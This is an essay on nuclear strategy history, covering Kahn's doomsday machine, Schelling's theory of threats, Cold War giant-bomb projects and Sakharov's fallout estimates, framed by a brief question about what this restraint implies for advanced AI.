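# Why no state built a doomsday device, and what that implies for AI

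## What counts as a doomsday device, and what states built instead

A doomsday device is a weapon whose purpose or certain effect is to kill most or all of humanity, including its builders. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the hydrogen bomb made it reasonable to ask whether one country could destroy everybody. On the public record, no state has built such a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union did design enormous bombs, several governments studied weapons that would spread radioactive contamination, and the Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation. Why they went no further now matters for AI as well as for history, because some researchers think that advanced AI could kill its makers along with everyone else. Whether states would hold back from building it depends partly on whether their reasons for not building a doomsday device still apply.

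### Kahn's three imaginary machines

The standard picture of a doomsday device comes from Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) describes three devices that he called "idealized (almost caricaturized)". Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. All three devices are meant to deter, or prevent an attack by threatening the attacker with something worse. Kahn distinguished three types of deterrence by what they prevent: a direct attack on the United States (Type I), severe aggression against someone else (Type II), and minor provocations (Type III).

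The first device is the Doomsday Machine. Kahn imagined that a country could, for about $10 billion, build a machine whose only function is to destroy all human life. The machine is out of the enemy's reach and connected by computer to hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the machine without any human decision. This kills the attackers, the Americans, and the people of countries that had no part in the war.

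The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the same threat to Types II and III, so a much smaller offence can trigger it. The United States publishes a "criminal code" listing everything the Soviet Union may not do. The machine's computer monitors world affairs, and any violation makes the machine blow up the world.

With the Homicide Pact Machine, an attack automatically leads to the destruction of both enemy countries, but the dying stops, at least in principle, at their borders. Kahn added the condition that neither side may "cheat" by buying forces that could destroy the other's weapons and so protect its own society. He thought this arrangement clearly better for neutrals than the Doomsday Machine. (*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a later digest of his work, describes the Homicide Pact as world destruction too, which blurs Kahn's distinction.) The Homicide Pact Machine is not a doomsday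 device on the definition above, because it kills two nations and is not aimed at the rest.

Kahn used the doomsday machine to test a common view of deterrence. In 1960 many strategists and laymen assumed that a nuclear war would be total and automatic, and that the threat of such a war was the best protection against it. If one really believed in massive retaliation, then a machine that destroyed the world when attacked was the "ideal" deterrent, as the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* summarises his point. Readers who found the machine abhorrent therefore had reason to reconsider the premise. Kahn himself rejected the machine, chiefly because nobody could control it.

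Most people know the doomsday machine from Stanley Kubrick's film comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). Daniel Ellsberg, who was Kahn's colleague at RAND and helped to draft American nuclear war plans in the early 1960s, writes in *Omnicide* that Kubrick discussed the idea with Kahn and took both the name and the concept from him. In the film, a rogue American general sends bombers against the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has a device that will cover the earth in lethal fallout if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm the device. Strangelove, the president's adviser, objects that the "whole point" of the machine is lost if its owner keeps it secret. The Soviet premier had planned to announce it at a Party Congress on Monday. The political scientist Lindley (2009) concludes from the scene that a threat creates no fear until someone communicates it.

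### Four classes of weapon

A bomb's yield is the energy of its explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons, a megaton a million and a gigaton a billion. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons. The largest bomb in the American arsenal in 2021 had a yield of 1.2 megatons, eighty times as much, according to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021). The largest ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, reached 50 megatons. Kahn wrote that the move from kiloton to multi-megaton bombs changed the question from how much would be destroyed to whether the nation would continue at all.

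Assured retaliation is the ability to strike back with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that has it can deter an attack without being able to stop one. In a decapitation strike, the attacker tries to kill the other country's leaders and cut its command links before anyone can order the retaliation. A government that fears such a strike has a motive to let a machine pass on the order, or even decide whether to retaliate.

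| Class | Main cases | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Device meant to kill everyone | Kahn's Doomsday Machine, 1960 (imaginary) | No evidence that any state built one |
| Very large bombs | Gnomon and Sundial (US, proposed 1954); RDS-202 (USSR, 1956–58); Tsar Bomba (USSR, 1961) | Only Tsar Bomba exploded, at half its designed yield |
| Contamination weapons | US (1940s–50s); USSR (from 1947); UK (1940–early 1950s); Egypt (early 1960s, uncertain); Iraq (1980s) | At least three states tested them; no known deployment |
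| Automatic retaliation | Perimeter, or "Dead Hand" (USSR, in service from 1985) | Partly automated |

The table puts radiological weapons and salted bombs in one class, contamination weapons, because both were meant to harm people chiefly through the radioactive material they left behind. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, the main comparative history of the subject, treats the two separately. It defines a radiological weapon as one that disperses radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Salted bombs are proposed nuclear bombs meant to increase lasting fallout, and the cobalt bomb is the best-known example.

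The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* combines the last three classes: very large hydrogen bombs, a contaminating material, and a computer that sets it off. States worked on each of these parts, in different decades and for different reasons, but as far as anyone outside government knows, they never put them together. A lack of interest in the individual parts therefore doesn't explain their restraint.

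This sorting depends on purpose as well as power. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) retells an anecdote about Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, who is said to have kept a list of hypothetical weapons on his office blackboard during the Second World War. The delivery method listed for the largest was "Backyard", because a bomb that would probably kill everyone on Earth did not need to be carried anywhere. Armed forces put a great deal of effort into getting weapons to particular targets, which would be pointless for a true doomsday device. The bombs in the second row of the table were a different sort of weapon. Even Sundial, which Teller proposed at 10,000 megatons, two hundred times the yield of the Tsar Bomba as tested, came out of a search for "much bigger bangs" and had no stated aim of ending the species.

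Ellsberg disputes the first row. He argues that the American and Russian arsenals, together with their war plans and alert procedures, already amount to doomsday machines, although neither country set out to acquire one. His argument is about the likely effect of using them, so it can be right even if nobody built a device to cause doomsday.

### Five explanations and a test

There are five common explanations for the restraint. The first is deterrence logic. A country that can already guarantee retaliation gains little by threatening to kill its own people and those of neutral countries too, and the outcome is much worse if the threat fails. The second is military usefulness. Armed forces want weapons that do a particular job, such as destroying a base or closing off a stretch of ground, better than the weapons they have, and they have no need to destroy the world.

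The role of cost is harder to pin down, because people have cited it both for and against building a doomsday device. Kahn thought a doomsday project would be cheap compared with other strategic systems, but expensive enough to face a budget review that it could never pass. The ambassador in *Dr. Strangelove* says one reason for building the machine was that it cost only a small fraction of one year's defence spending.

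A norm is a shared standard of conduct that states follow even when it disadvantages them and no one can force them to. The relevant norm here would be a revulsion against weapons that kill whole populations, and Kahn mentioned the "repugnance" that policy-makers felt for a device aimed at their own people. Finally, secrecy can restrain states in two ways. It removes the point of a deterrent, as Strangelove complains, and it can slow an arms race, since a state cannot copy a project it has not heard of. American intelligence misjudged the Soviet radiological programme, which ran for about a decade, and Potter and colleagues think this partly explains why American advocates of such weapons never used a foreign threat to win support.

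Any of these explanations sounds plausible if it only has to explain why something did not happen. A good explanation must also predict which projects went ahead and which stopped. If revulsion at mass killing were the only reason, no government would have ordered a 100-megaton bomb, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered one. If cost were the only reason, the cheap options would have survived. Radiological weapons attracted some defence officials because they looked easy to manufacture, yet every known programme ended without deployment. Deterrence logic is a better start because it predicts no doomsday device but some interest in a backup system for retaliation, which is roughly what happened. It is less clear what it predicts about the giant bomb, which Khrushchev wanted to hang over the capitalists "like a sword of Damocles".

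Potter and colleagues use a method called structured, focused comparison, in which they ask the same questions about every case: who proposed the weapon, what threat or mission they had in mind, what competed with it for money, and what was happening when it ended. The method suits this kind of problem because timing can separate explanations that otherwise look alike. For example, British interest in radiological weapons effectively ended when Britain tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1952. That timing fits the arrival of a more useful weapon better than it fits new moral objections, since the replacement was also a weapon of mass destruction.

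Their work raises two complications. First, weapons programmes also depend on factors that are not on the list of five, including prestige, bargaining between government departments, and the energy of individual sponsors. The Soviet RDS-202 bomb lost momentum when officials postponed its test over doubts about its effects, and then lost its sponsor when the minister Avraamiy Zavenyagin died on the last day of 1956. No general theory of restraint can establish whether it would have gone ahead had he lived. Second, Potter and colleagues found no single theory that explained the rise and fall of all five radiological programmes they studied, so one explanation is unlikely to cover giant bombs and automatic retaliation as well.

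### How much the record can prove

Four state programmes for radiological weapons are indisputable. Much of the evidence for a fifth, in Egypt, is circumstantial and comes from Israeli claims and the testimony of a self-proclaimed arms merchant who was probably an Israeli intelligence asset. A handful of giant bombs and one well-known system for automatic retaliation bring the total to about ten cases. Most come from two rival states that watched and imitated each other, so the cases are too few and too closely connected to distinguish cleanly between five explanations.

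Many of the records are also unavailable. Most of Teller's 1954 testimony about Gnomon and Sundial remains classified. The British government closed its files on radiological weapons in 2018, without explanation, and reopened them in 2020. When Potter and colleagues interviewed international inspectors who had investigated Iraq's weapons, some remembered little about the radiological programme or had never known the details. Nobody had published a comparative study of the American and Soviet radiological weapons efforts until 2020, when Meyer, Bidgood and Potter did so in *Death Dust*, an article with the same main title as the later book.

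New documents can change historical accounts as well as add detail to them. For decades, people in both the United States and the Soviet Union dismissed the Tsar Bomba as a political stunt. Wellerstein concludes that American officials took it far more seriously as a weapon than they admitted. He draws on declassified files from the Kennedy administration and on memoirs by Soviet weapons workers that had only recently become available outside Russia. The memoirs have weaknesses as evidence, since the workers wrote them long after the events and often had reputations to protect.

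It is also hard to prove that no state ever built a doomsday device. Ellsberg reports that in 1961 Kahn was sure neither superpower had a Doomsday Machine or would build one, but Kahn was well placed to hear only of an American project, not a Soviet one. Ellsberg also warns that officials who know about nuclear war plans keep quiet to protect their clearances and future consulting work, which leaves scholars and journalists badly informed.

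As Strangelove pointed out, a state that built a doomsday device to deter its enemies would have had every reason to announce it, and no state has. But the Soviet Union did not publicly announce Perimeter, which was also meant to guarantee retaliation. The case that no state secretly built a doomsday device is therefore strong but not conclusive. The case that no state studied one on paper is much weaker, and a closed archive could plausibly hold such a study.

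## Why a doomsday device makes a poor deterrent

In theory, a doomsday device is the strongest deterrent a state could own, because nothing an attacker might win would make up for being dead. In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), Herman Kahn rated the device on six qualities that a deterrent should have. He expected it to beat any existing or proposed weapon on five of them, but he rejected it because of the sixth.

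### Kahn's six criteria

| Quality | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Best available | No one can devise a worse threat |
| Inexorable | Best available | An enemy could hardly destroy it first, and neither pity nor threats could weaken its resolve |
| Persuasive | Best available | Anyone can understand what it does |
| Cheap | Probably best | A hypothetical $10 billion, which is small beside other weapons spending |
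| Not accident-prone | Better than its rivals, but still unacceptable | It has few buttons, so its builders can see where trouble might start |
| Controllable | Fails | Nobody can intervene once it starts |

Kahn's $10 billion figure was an assumption. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a RAND memorandum by Albert Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), reports that the American defence budget rose to about $60 billion during the Korean War. (John Wohlstetter, who compiled the digest of Kahn's work, is a different person.) On those figures either superpower could probably have afforded a doomsday machine, so cost alone doesn't explain why neither built one.

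Kahn thought a Doomsday Machine less likely to be set off by accident or without authorisation than missile submarines or bombers on airborne alert, which involve many more people and buttons. He still thought the chance too high to accept, because an accident with the machine would kill everyone. His trigger, five nuclear explosions over the United States, also did not distinguish American bombs from enemy ones. Later in the same article, he imagines an American submarine accidentally firing missiles at its own country. If five of them exploded there, they would set off the machine.

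The machine fails on control in two ways. If deterrence fails, Kahn wrote, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". On the number of deaths, he thought the United States and its NATO allies would reluctantly live with the possibility of one or two hundred million deaths in a nuclear war, because they considered such a war unlikely. He believed they would not accept a system that put one or two billion lives at risk, even if it further reduced the chance of war. Given an open choice, they would seriously consider a weaker deterrent that did less damage when it failed.

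"Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," wrote the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling (1960) in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. A false alarm or a stray missile starts a war only if somebody decides to respond to it. Schelling therefore wanted nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so that leaders would have time to find out what had happened. The Doomsday Machine, which Kahn imagined thousands of feet underground, would survive almost anything, so it could wait longer than any other weapon before responding. But it would respond automatically, so nobody could use that time to check whether the alarm was real.

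Kahn also considered having national leaders trigger the machine instead of a computer. He thought this version was still not controllable enough, because neither the United States nor NATO would spend billions to give a few people the power to kill everyone on earth. The threat is also less believable when a leader has to carry it out, because setting off the machine after an attack would save nobody and kill all the survivors.

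The same doubt applies to ordinary retaliation. In 1969 President Nixon learned that his only practical response to a Soviet nuclear attack would kill tens of millions of people within hours. His adviser Henry Kissinger reportedly asked how anyone could rationally decide to kill eighty million, as the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy recounts in *Inference* (2019). Kahn scored inexorability and controllability separately, but a designer can't maximize both, because the threat is most convincing when nobody can call it off. The Soviet Perimeter system was a compromise between the two because it automated only part of the process.

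### Why anyone would make a ruinous threat

Schelling worked out the theory behind this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He defined a threat as a declaration that you will do something you would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. If I threaten to blow us both up unless you close the window, you have no reason to believe me. To be believed, I need a commitment, which is a step that removes my option of backing down or makes backing down much worse for me. For example, a driver can go too fast to stop, or a ruler can give the power to punish to sadists, who will want to use it. The Doomsday Machine is an extreme version of the driver's commitment, because no one can stop it once it is triggered.

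It can be rational to make such a commitment even though carrying it out would be ruinous. The commitment may persuade the opponent to give way, in which case it does no harm. If he defies it, carrying out the threat can no longer prevent anything and only adds to the damage. Schelling also argued that a threat need not hurt the other side more than the side making it, because an opponent who believes the threat considers only what he himself stands to lose. A suicidal threat can therefore work, so the fact that the machine would kill its owner does not by itself make it a poor deterrent.

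A doomsday device makes a poor deterrent because the threat is so large. Schelling observed that a threat, unlike a promise, has to be carried out when it fails, so the size of an excessive threat becomes a problem only then. It may fail because the opponent misunderstands it, cannot comply, or wants something the threatener did not expect. The device may also go off by itself when no one has done what it was meant to deter.

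His remedy was to threaten a chance of disaster instead of certain disaster. The opponent scores 0 if he complies, 1 if he gets away with defiance, and −X if disaster follows. The threatener scores 1 if the opponent complies, 0 if the opponent gets away with defiance, and −Y if disaster follows. P is the chance that the opponent will defy the threat whatever its size, and π is the chance that defiance leads to disaster. The threat can change the opponent's mind only if π is greater than 1/(1 + X). It is worth making only if π is also less than (1 − P)/(P × Y).

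Suppose, for illustration, that X and Y are both 1,000 and P is 1%. Any chance of disaster above about 0.1% is then enough to deter, and any chance below 9.9% is worth threatening. Certain disaster is not worth threatening, because the threatener's expected result is 0.99 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, which is an average loss of about nine times what he hoped to gain. The Doomsday Machine fixes π at 100%, although on these numbers 1% would have deterred just as well.

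A leader can't produce a 1% threat by announcing it. If he says that he *may* act, he admits he still has a choice, and the opponent will expect him to choose survival. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. A passenger in a small boat will worry if someone rocks it, even if neither of them wants to drown. In the same way, a limited war raises the risk that panic, false alarms or misread intentions will lead to a general war that neither side wants. If the opponent ignores a 5% risk, both sides still have a 95% chance of surviving.

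Schelling imagined an automatic device, a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. Each spin has a known chance of provoking total war, and nobody can stop the wheel until the Russians meet the owner's demands. As with Kahn's doomsday machine, the owner gives up control. But the opponent can end the danger by complying, and the chance of war on any one day is small. Schelling stressed that it had to be small, because otherwise the war might come before the enemy had time to give in.

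The Doomsday Machine also adds certainty where deterrence needs it least, because most people already expect a country to fight for its own territory. Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had first calculated whether they should. Declaring war over Poland, however, was a matter of policy, and such commitments are easier to doubt. Threats to retaliate are therefore least credible for attacks on allies and for smaller provocations, which Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine was meant to deter. Kahn thought that nobody could write clear enough rules for it, and that the first disagreement over what they meant would blow up the world.

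### A break-even calculation

A simple sum shows how safe a doomsday machine would have to be. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack under ordinary retaliation, and *b* the chance under the machine. Let *f* be the yearly chance that the machine goes off without an attack. *L* is the loss from an ordinary nuclear war, and *E* is the loss of everyone. The machine is worth having only if

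(b + f) × E < a × L

If *a* is 1% and *E* is ten times *L*, then *b* + *f* must be below 0.1% a year. The factor of ten matches the jump in casualties that Kahn thought the public would refuse. It is a low estimate, which favors the device, because about three billion people were alive in 1960, 15 to 30 times the one or two hundred million deaths that he took as the ordinary risk. Those ratios lower the limit to between about 0.03% and 0.07%. Counting the people who would never be born lowers it further.

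Even if the machine prevented every attack, making *b* zero, it would still fail this test with a false trigger rate above one in a thousand a year. The limit gets stricter as attack becomes less likely. If ordinary deterrence brings the yearly risk of attack down to 0.1%, the limit falls to 0.01%. A machine that only just met the first limit would have nearly a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone over a century.

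In practice *b* could not be zero, because accidents can't be deterred. Kahn listed accidental war first among the ways a war might start, although he thought it improbable. If just a tenth of the 1% comes from accidents, they alone would put the machine at its limit, before counting any faults of its own. Ordinary arsenals have false alarms too, and if these caused a war in another 1% of years, the machine's limit would double to 0.2%, which is still very demanding.

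The machine would be more useful against deliberate attacks, though less than its destructiveness suggests. Wohlstetter and Rowen thought the prospect of ten million deaths would not deter the Soviet Union in every crisis, since the country had lost more than twice that number in the Second World War and recovered. They considered 150 million "more than enough", so killing another two or three billion people would add little deterrence. But they also described deterrence as a comparison of risks. A government that expects the enemy to strike first may decide that attacking is safer than waiting, even if retaliation would be terrible. The best case for a doomsday machine is the narrow one that it might stop such a government, because no expected attack is worse than certain death for everyone.

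Some people reject the whole method of multiplying probabilities by losses. Dupuy argues that it means nothing when the loss is the apocalypse, and that no risk of it above zero is acceptable. His example comes from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The yearly limit in the example above is over three hundred times as high. Dupuy's rule would forbid a doomsday machine, but it would also forbid any nuclear arsenal with some chance of ending humanity, so it can't explain why states kept their arsenals and never built the machine.

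### Rivals, leaders and satisfied powers

The calculation so far assumes only one machine. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own, and every new owner adds another source of false triggers. With five machines, each one's risk of going off would have to stay below 0.02% a year to keep the total under 0.1%, even if nobody ever attacked. The machines' trigger rules could also conflict. Kahn joked that if both sides published a list of forbidden acts, the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side's machine. Many people would see building such a machine as the worst provocation short of an attack, and some would see it as worse than an attack.

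Kahn had once been wary of discussing the doomsday device, in case an over-enthusiastic colonel issued a formal requirement for it. But in two years of briefings, almost everyone rejected the idea. Senior officers thought the device looked unprofessional and feared it would lead to a fourth armed service, and senior civilians liked it even less. Kahn believed most decision-makers would rather come close to surrendering, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. Part of the objection was that the device would kill its owner's own people, which practical men seemed to think worse than being killed by an enemy's weapons, though he wrote that intellectuals might not see the difference.

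Only certain scientists and engineers were interested in a doomsday machine, which Kahn found disquieting. They cared so much about making deterrence effective that they ignored what would happen if it failed. Kahn's evidence is limited to impressions from his own briefings and doesn't directly cover Soviet officials, but it suggests that the people who would have had to approve an American machine did not want one.

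Leaving aside morality, politics and revulsion, Kahn's main reason for thinking neither superpower would build the machine was that both were satisfied with the status quo. The United States already had a great deal. The Soviet Union also had a lot, and expected to gain much more without excessive risk. A government in that position has little reason to risk everything for a better deterrent.

### A state with less to lose

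Kahn saw that this reason would not hold for every country. He worried about a state like Germany in 1933, rich and skilled enough to build advanced weapons and "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* he named China as the leading candidate for the next decade or two. According to Wohlstetter's digest, written fifty years later, China had turned out better than Kahn feared, but Iran, Pakistan and North Korea matched his description.

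The break-even sum is very different for such a state. Its leaders might expect a 20% chance each year of an attack that would destroy their country and kill them, and not care what happens to foreigners. For them *E* is no larger than *L*, because they lose everything either way, so the machine is worth having if *b* + *f* is below 20%. A device with a 5% yearly chance of going off by mistake could look worthwhile to them, although it would be a catastrophe for everyone else. The argument against doomsday machines therefore depends heavily on whether the owner cares about deaths in other countries.

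Kahn expected a state with a doomsday machine to use it as a shield, and not usually to threaten to end the world unless it got its way. Safe from direct attack, the state could bully its neighbours and threaten to destroy two or three cities of any country that interfered. He thought even an equal exchange of cities with the United States would suit China, because the losses would ruin the governing party in the United States but only inconvenience the Chinese government.

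The best reply is that a desperate state can get most of this protection from ordinary nuclear weapons. Schelling imagined a European country with a small nuclear force that wants the Soviet Union out of Hungary. The Russians would not believe a threat of all-out attack, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But the country could create a real risk by sending one missile a day over Soviet territory, each of which might explode. The policy is still reckless, but it needs only a small arsenal and the country can stop at any time.

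A doomsday machine would also be dangerous to acquire. Kahn thought building one would take so long that any crisis would be over before the work got going, and he expected the device to be possible within ten years, according to an extract from Ellsberg's memoir on the website of Chicago broadcaster WTTW. While building it, a state would provoke its enemies without yet being able to deter them. Kahn thought the United States would take desperate measures rather than submit to Soviet blackmail with such a machine, and that the two countries shared an interest in keeping it from third countries. The builder's allies would also have reason to help stop the project, since the machine would kill them too.

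This reply works only while doomsday machines are slow to build and hard to hide. Kahn reported that many scientists expected them to become clearly feasible and much cheaper than he had suggested. A state that could build one quickly and in secret would avoid the dangerous years of construction and could announce the finished machine. It might still prefer ordinary weapons, unless its arsenal was so small that an enemy could destroy it in a first strike. In that case the machine would provide a deterrent the state could not otherwise get. The reply also hardly applies to leaders who would rather destroy the world than lose.

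This reasoning is untested because, as far as anyone knows, no state has been both desperate enough to want a doomsday machine and able to build one. Weak states may have gone without one only because they lacked the means.

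## Giant bombs and the limits of their usefulness

The United States and the Soviet Union could have built much larger bombs than they deployed. Between 1954 and 1963 their officials considered at least six projects for giant bombs, with yields from about 20 to 10,000 megatons. They tested one, at half its design yield, and deployed none. These projects had sponsors, budgets and test dates, so the reasons people gave for stopping them are better evidence about restraint than Kahn's doomsday machine, which was only a thought experiment.

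### Teller's 10,000 megatons

By 1954 very large yields were no longer much of a technical problem. In March an American test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In July the two American weapons laboratories spoke to the General Advisory Committee, the scientific panel that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that developed American nuclear weapons.

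Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained that the United States did not know what weapons it wanted and so tried "to be able to do anything". Wellerstein recounts that Bradbury thought a bomb of about 3 megatons that aircraft could easily carry met every strategic need, and that new work should go into smaller weapons. Teller, from the rival laboratory at Livermore, also asked for smaller bombs, but he proposed two giant ones as well, Gnomon at 1,000 megatons and Sundial at 10,000. According to a 1963 study, a 10,000-megaton explosion 45 kilometres up could start fires across an area 800 kilometres wide, about the size of France.

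The committee's minutes record that one member, Whitman, "had been shocked" because the bomb would contaminate the earth. Another, Fisk, wanted to know how much of Livermore's effort was going into it. The chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, who in 1949 had advised against developing the hydrogen bomb at all, dismissed the proposal as an "advertising stunt". He had some grounds for this, because Teller had reason to want a bold new idea. Livermore's only hydrogen bomb in that spring's tests had failed, and the AEC had cancelled another of Teller's designs.

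Rabi was wrong about Gnomon, though. By March 1955 Livermore had written at least 40 reports on it, as Wellerstein learned from a freedom of information request. The government released the reports with nearly every word removed except the dates and report numbers. The laboratory planned to test a prototype in 1956, and a memo from December 1955 about the risk of causing a tsunami mentions a 60-megaton test. The prototype test never took place, and the reason is not in the public record. A scientist who had worked with Teller told Wellerstein that Teller was serious about the 10,000-megaton bomb "until the next enthusiasm took over". The advisers' shock did not end the project, since work continued for several years after they expressed it.

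### What stopped the projects of the 1950s

The first Soviet giant bomb, RDS-202, got further than Gnomon. The minister Avraamiy Zavenyagin proposed it in late 1955 as an enlarged version of the existing Soviet hydrogen bomb, and one document gives its yield as 20 to 30 megatons. It weighed about 25 tons and was almost too big for Soviet machine shops to make, but the scientists had it ready to test by the autumn of 1956. Officials postponed the test because the scientists could not predict the weather well enough to know how far the blast would reach or where the fallout would land. After Zavenyagin's death, the government put the bomb into storage in March 1957 and decided in 1958 to dismantle it and keep only the casing.

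In the United States, the pressure for a giant bomb came from Strategic Air Command, which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers. It wanted a 60-megaton bomb to destroy cities and crack open command posts inside mountains, and General Thomas Power made the bomb the command's top priority in 1957. After Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), raised moral objections with President Eisenhower, the Pentagon and the AEC studied whether the country needed the bomb. They concluded that it was probably "not appropriate", mainly because they expected bad publicity at home and abroad. They did not accept Murray's moral argument, and wrote that using a large bomb was morally no different from using any other weapon of mass destruction.

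Strategic Air Command kept pushing for a giant bomb and expected a test in 1958, but Eisenhower had limited that year's whole test series to 15 megatons. Livermore then offered to supply 45- or 60-megaton versions without testing them. The United States built about 500 Mark 41s, the largest bomb it ever fielded, each with a yield of about 25 megatons.

In 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Air Force chief of staff asked about bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons. His staff concluded that using a 1,000-megaton weapon might be "feasible but not desirable". Lethal radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders, and a test might be impractical. In April 1959 the Air Force Council put off taking a position. This was not a refusal, but the objection about spreading radioactivity would apply even more strongly to a doomsday device.

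### A bomb built to frighten

The Tsar Bomba, by contrast, was meant to make Khrushchev look tough to President Kennedy, whom he judged weak, during a crisis over Berlin. In 1961 the Soviet Union had a huge army but very few missiles that could reach the United States, which had many times more nuclear weapons and kept many of them near Soviet borders. Both superpowers had voluntarily stopped nuclear testing at the end of 1958. On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he was going to resume it.

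Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued that more tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev snapped that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. At the same meeting somebody (accounts disagree about who) proposed a 100-megaton bomb, and Khrushchev eagerly took up the idea. The scientists had already been thinking about such a bomb, partly because the foreign press had speculated in May 1960 about bombs in the gigaton range. They had planned a smaller experiment, but decided to attempt the full-scale bomb after they came across the old RDS-202 casing, apparently because of its size.

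Khrushchev announced his weapon before testing it, whereas the premier in *Dr. Strangelove* was still waiting to announce his at a Party Congress. On 17 October, Khrushchev told the Soviet Party Congress that the tests would probably end with a 50-megaton explosion. He said the Soviet Union also had a 100-megaton bomb but would not explode it for now because it might break the country's own windows. The delegates applauded. Ten days later the United Nations appealed to him to cancel the test, but on 30 October a bomber dropped the device over Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. The explosion destroyed wooden houses hundreds of kilometres away and cut off radio communications for most of an hour.

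Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, two physicists who worked on the test, wrote in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* that the bomb "was never a weapon". They called it a "one-time demonstration of force" and said the government publicised it in advance because publicity was part of the purpose. They also rejected the test site director's claim that the Soviet Union needed superbombs because its missiles were inaccurate. Both men had reason to prefer an account in which nobody meant to drop their bomb on a city. But their account fits what happened next, since Khrushchev got his demonstration from a single explosion and the Soviet Union did not go on to field the bomb.

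The scientists had no technical reason to stop there. In their final report before the test, they wrote that success would open the way to a device of "practically unlimited power". After the test succeeded on 30 October 1961, Soviet leaders had good grounds to believe they could build something much closer to a doomsday device, but as far as anyone knows, they did not try.

### Sakharov's estimate

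Sakharov ran the project despite having published an estimate of the harm such tests would do. In Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, the argument starts from the fact that every nuclear explosion in the air creates radioactive carbon. Living things absorb it, and it takes thousands of years to decay. He multiplied three numbers:

- the dose that one megaton would eventually give each person, 0.00075 roentgen (a unit of radiation)
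- the chance of serious harm, 3 in 10,000 for each roentgen
- a future world population of 30 billion.

The product is about 6,750 victims per megaton, though he gave the figure as 6,600. These victims would be spread over roughly 8,000 years. Other kinds of fallout brought the total to about 10,000. Later writers often describe these victims as deaths, but his count also includes cases of hereditary disease and other illness.

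On the carbon figure alone, a 100-megaton explosion would harm 660,000 people and a 50-megaton explosion 330,000. Sakharov altered the test bomb to release half the energy it could have, with far less fallout. At full power, according to Wellerstein, it would have produced about half as much of the main radioactive debris as all the nuclear tests before the 1958 pause. In its secret film of the test, the Soviet government called the bomb "clean". Sakharov had written three years earlier that such claims had no basis, because even a clean bomb produces radioactive carbon.

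Sakharov's estimate has held up fairly well. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022), the physicist Frank von Hippel applied it to all 440 megatons ever tested in the atmosphere and got about 3 million people seriously harmed. Modern figures for dose and risk give 1.3 to 5.2 million. Sakharov overestimated the future population but underestimated the risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancel out. Both calculations assume that harm is proportional to dose, even when the dose is tiny. Nobody can check the result directly, because the extra cases will be lost among the far larger number of cancers with other causes.

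Sakharov's objections reduced the bomb's yield but did not prevent the test. By his own figures, he was helping to injure or kill hundreds of thousands of people, and he gave several reasons for going ahead. He had protested against new tests, and Khrushchev had overruled him. He also hoped that a record-breaking explosion would make the test series so productive that it "would be the last one". Adamsky and Smirnov add that he wanted to show politicians that nobody could win a nuclear war. But testing continued. The two superpowers carried out 176 tests in 1961 and 1962, with a combined yield of 264 megatons by von Hippel's figures, and the continued Soviet testing led to Sakharov's final break with the weapons programme.

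### Why ten smaller bombs do more damage

When American newspapers began to speculate about 100-megaton bombs in 1961, some scientists replied that a bomb that size was too big to be practical. They pointed out that an explosion expands in three dimensions, so the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its yield. Multiplying the yield by ten multiplies that distance by about 2.15. A 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to about 15 kilometres, and a 100-megaton bomb out to about 33.

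The area of a circle is proportional to the square of its radius, so a 100-megaton bomb damages about 4.6 times as much ground as a 10-megaton bomb. Ten 10-megaton bombs have the same total yield as the 100-megaton bomb, but they damage more than twice as much ground if their circles do not overlap. They are also easier to deliver, because a bomb's weight is roughly proportional to its yield. A 100-megaton bomb weighs about ten times as much as a 10-megaton one and is much harder to fit into an aircraft or on top of a missile.

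A 100-megaton bomb has about twice the damage radius of a 10-megaton bomb. Popular accounts often call it only about twice as damaging, which understates the difference in area destroyed, as readers of Wellerstein's history pointed out to him. Replying to one of them under the blog post *The possibility of bigger bangs*, Wellerstein (2021) explained that planners cared more about distance, because it determined how far a bomb could miss and still destroy its target. By that measure, the extra yield is even less useful, since a bomb ten times as powerful can miss by only about twice as far.

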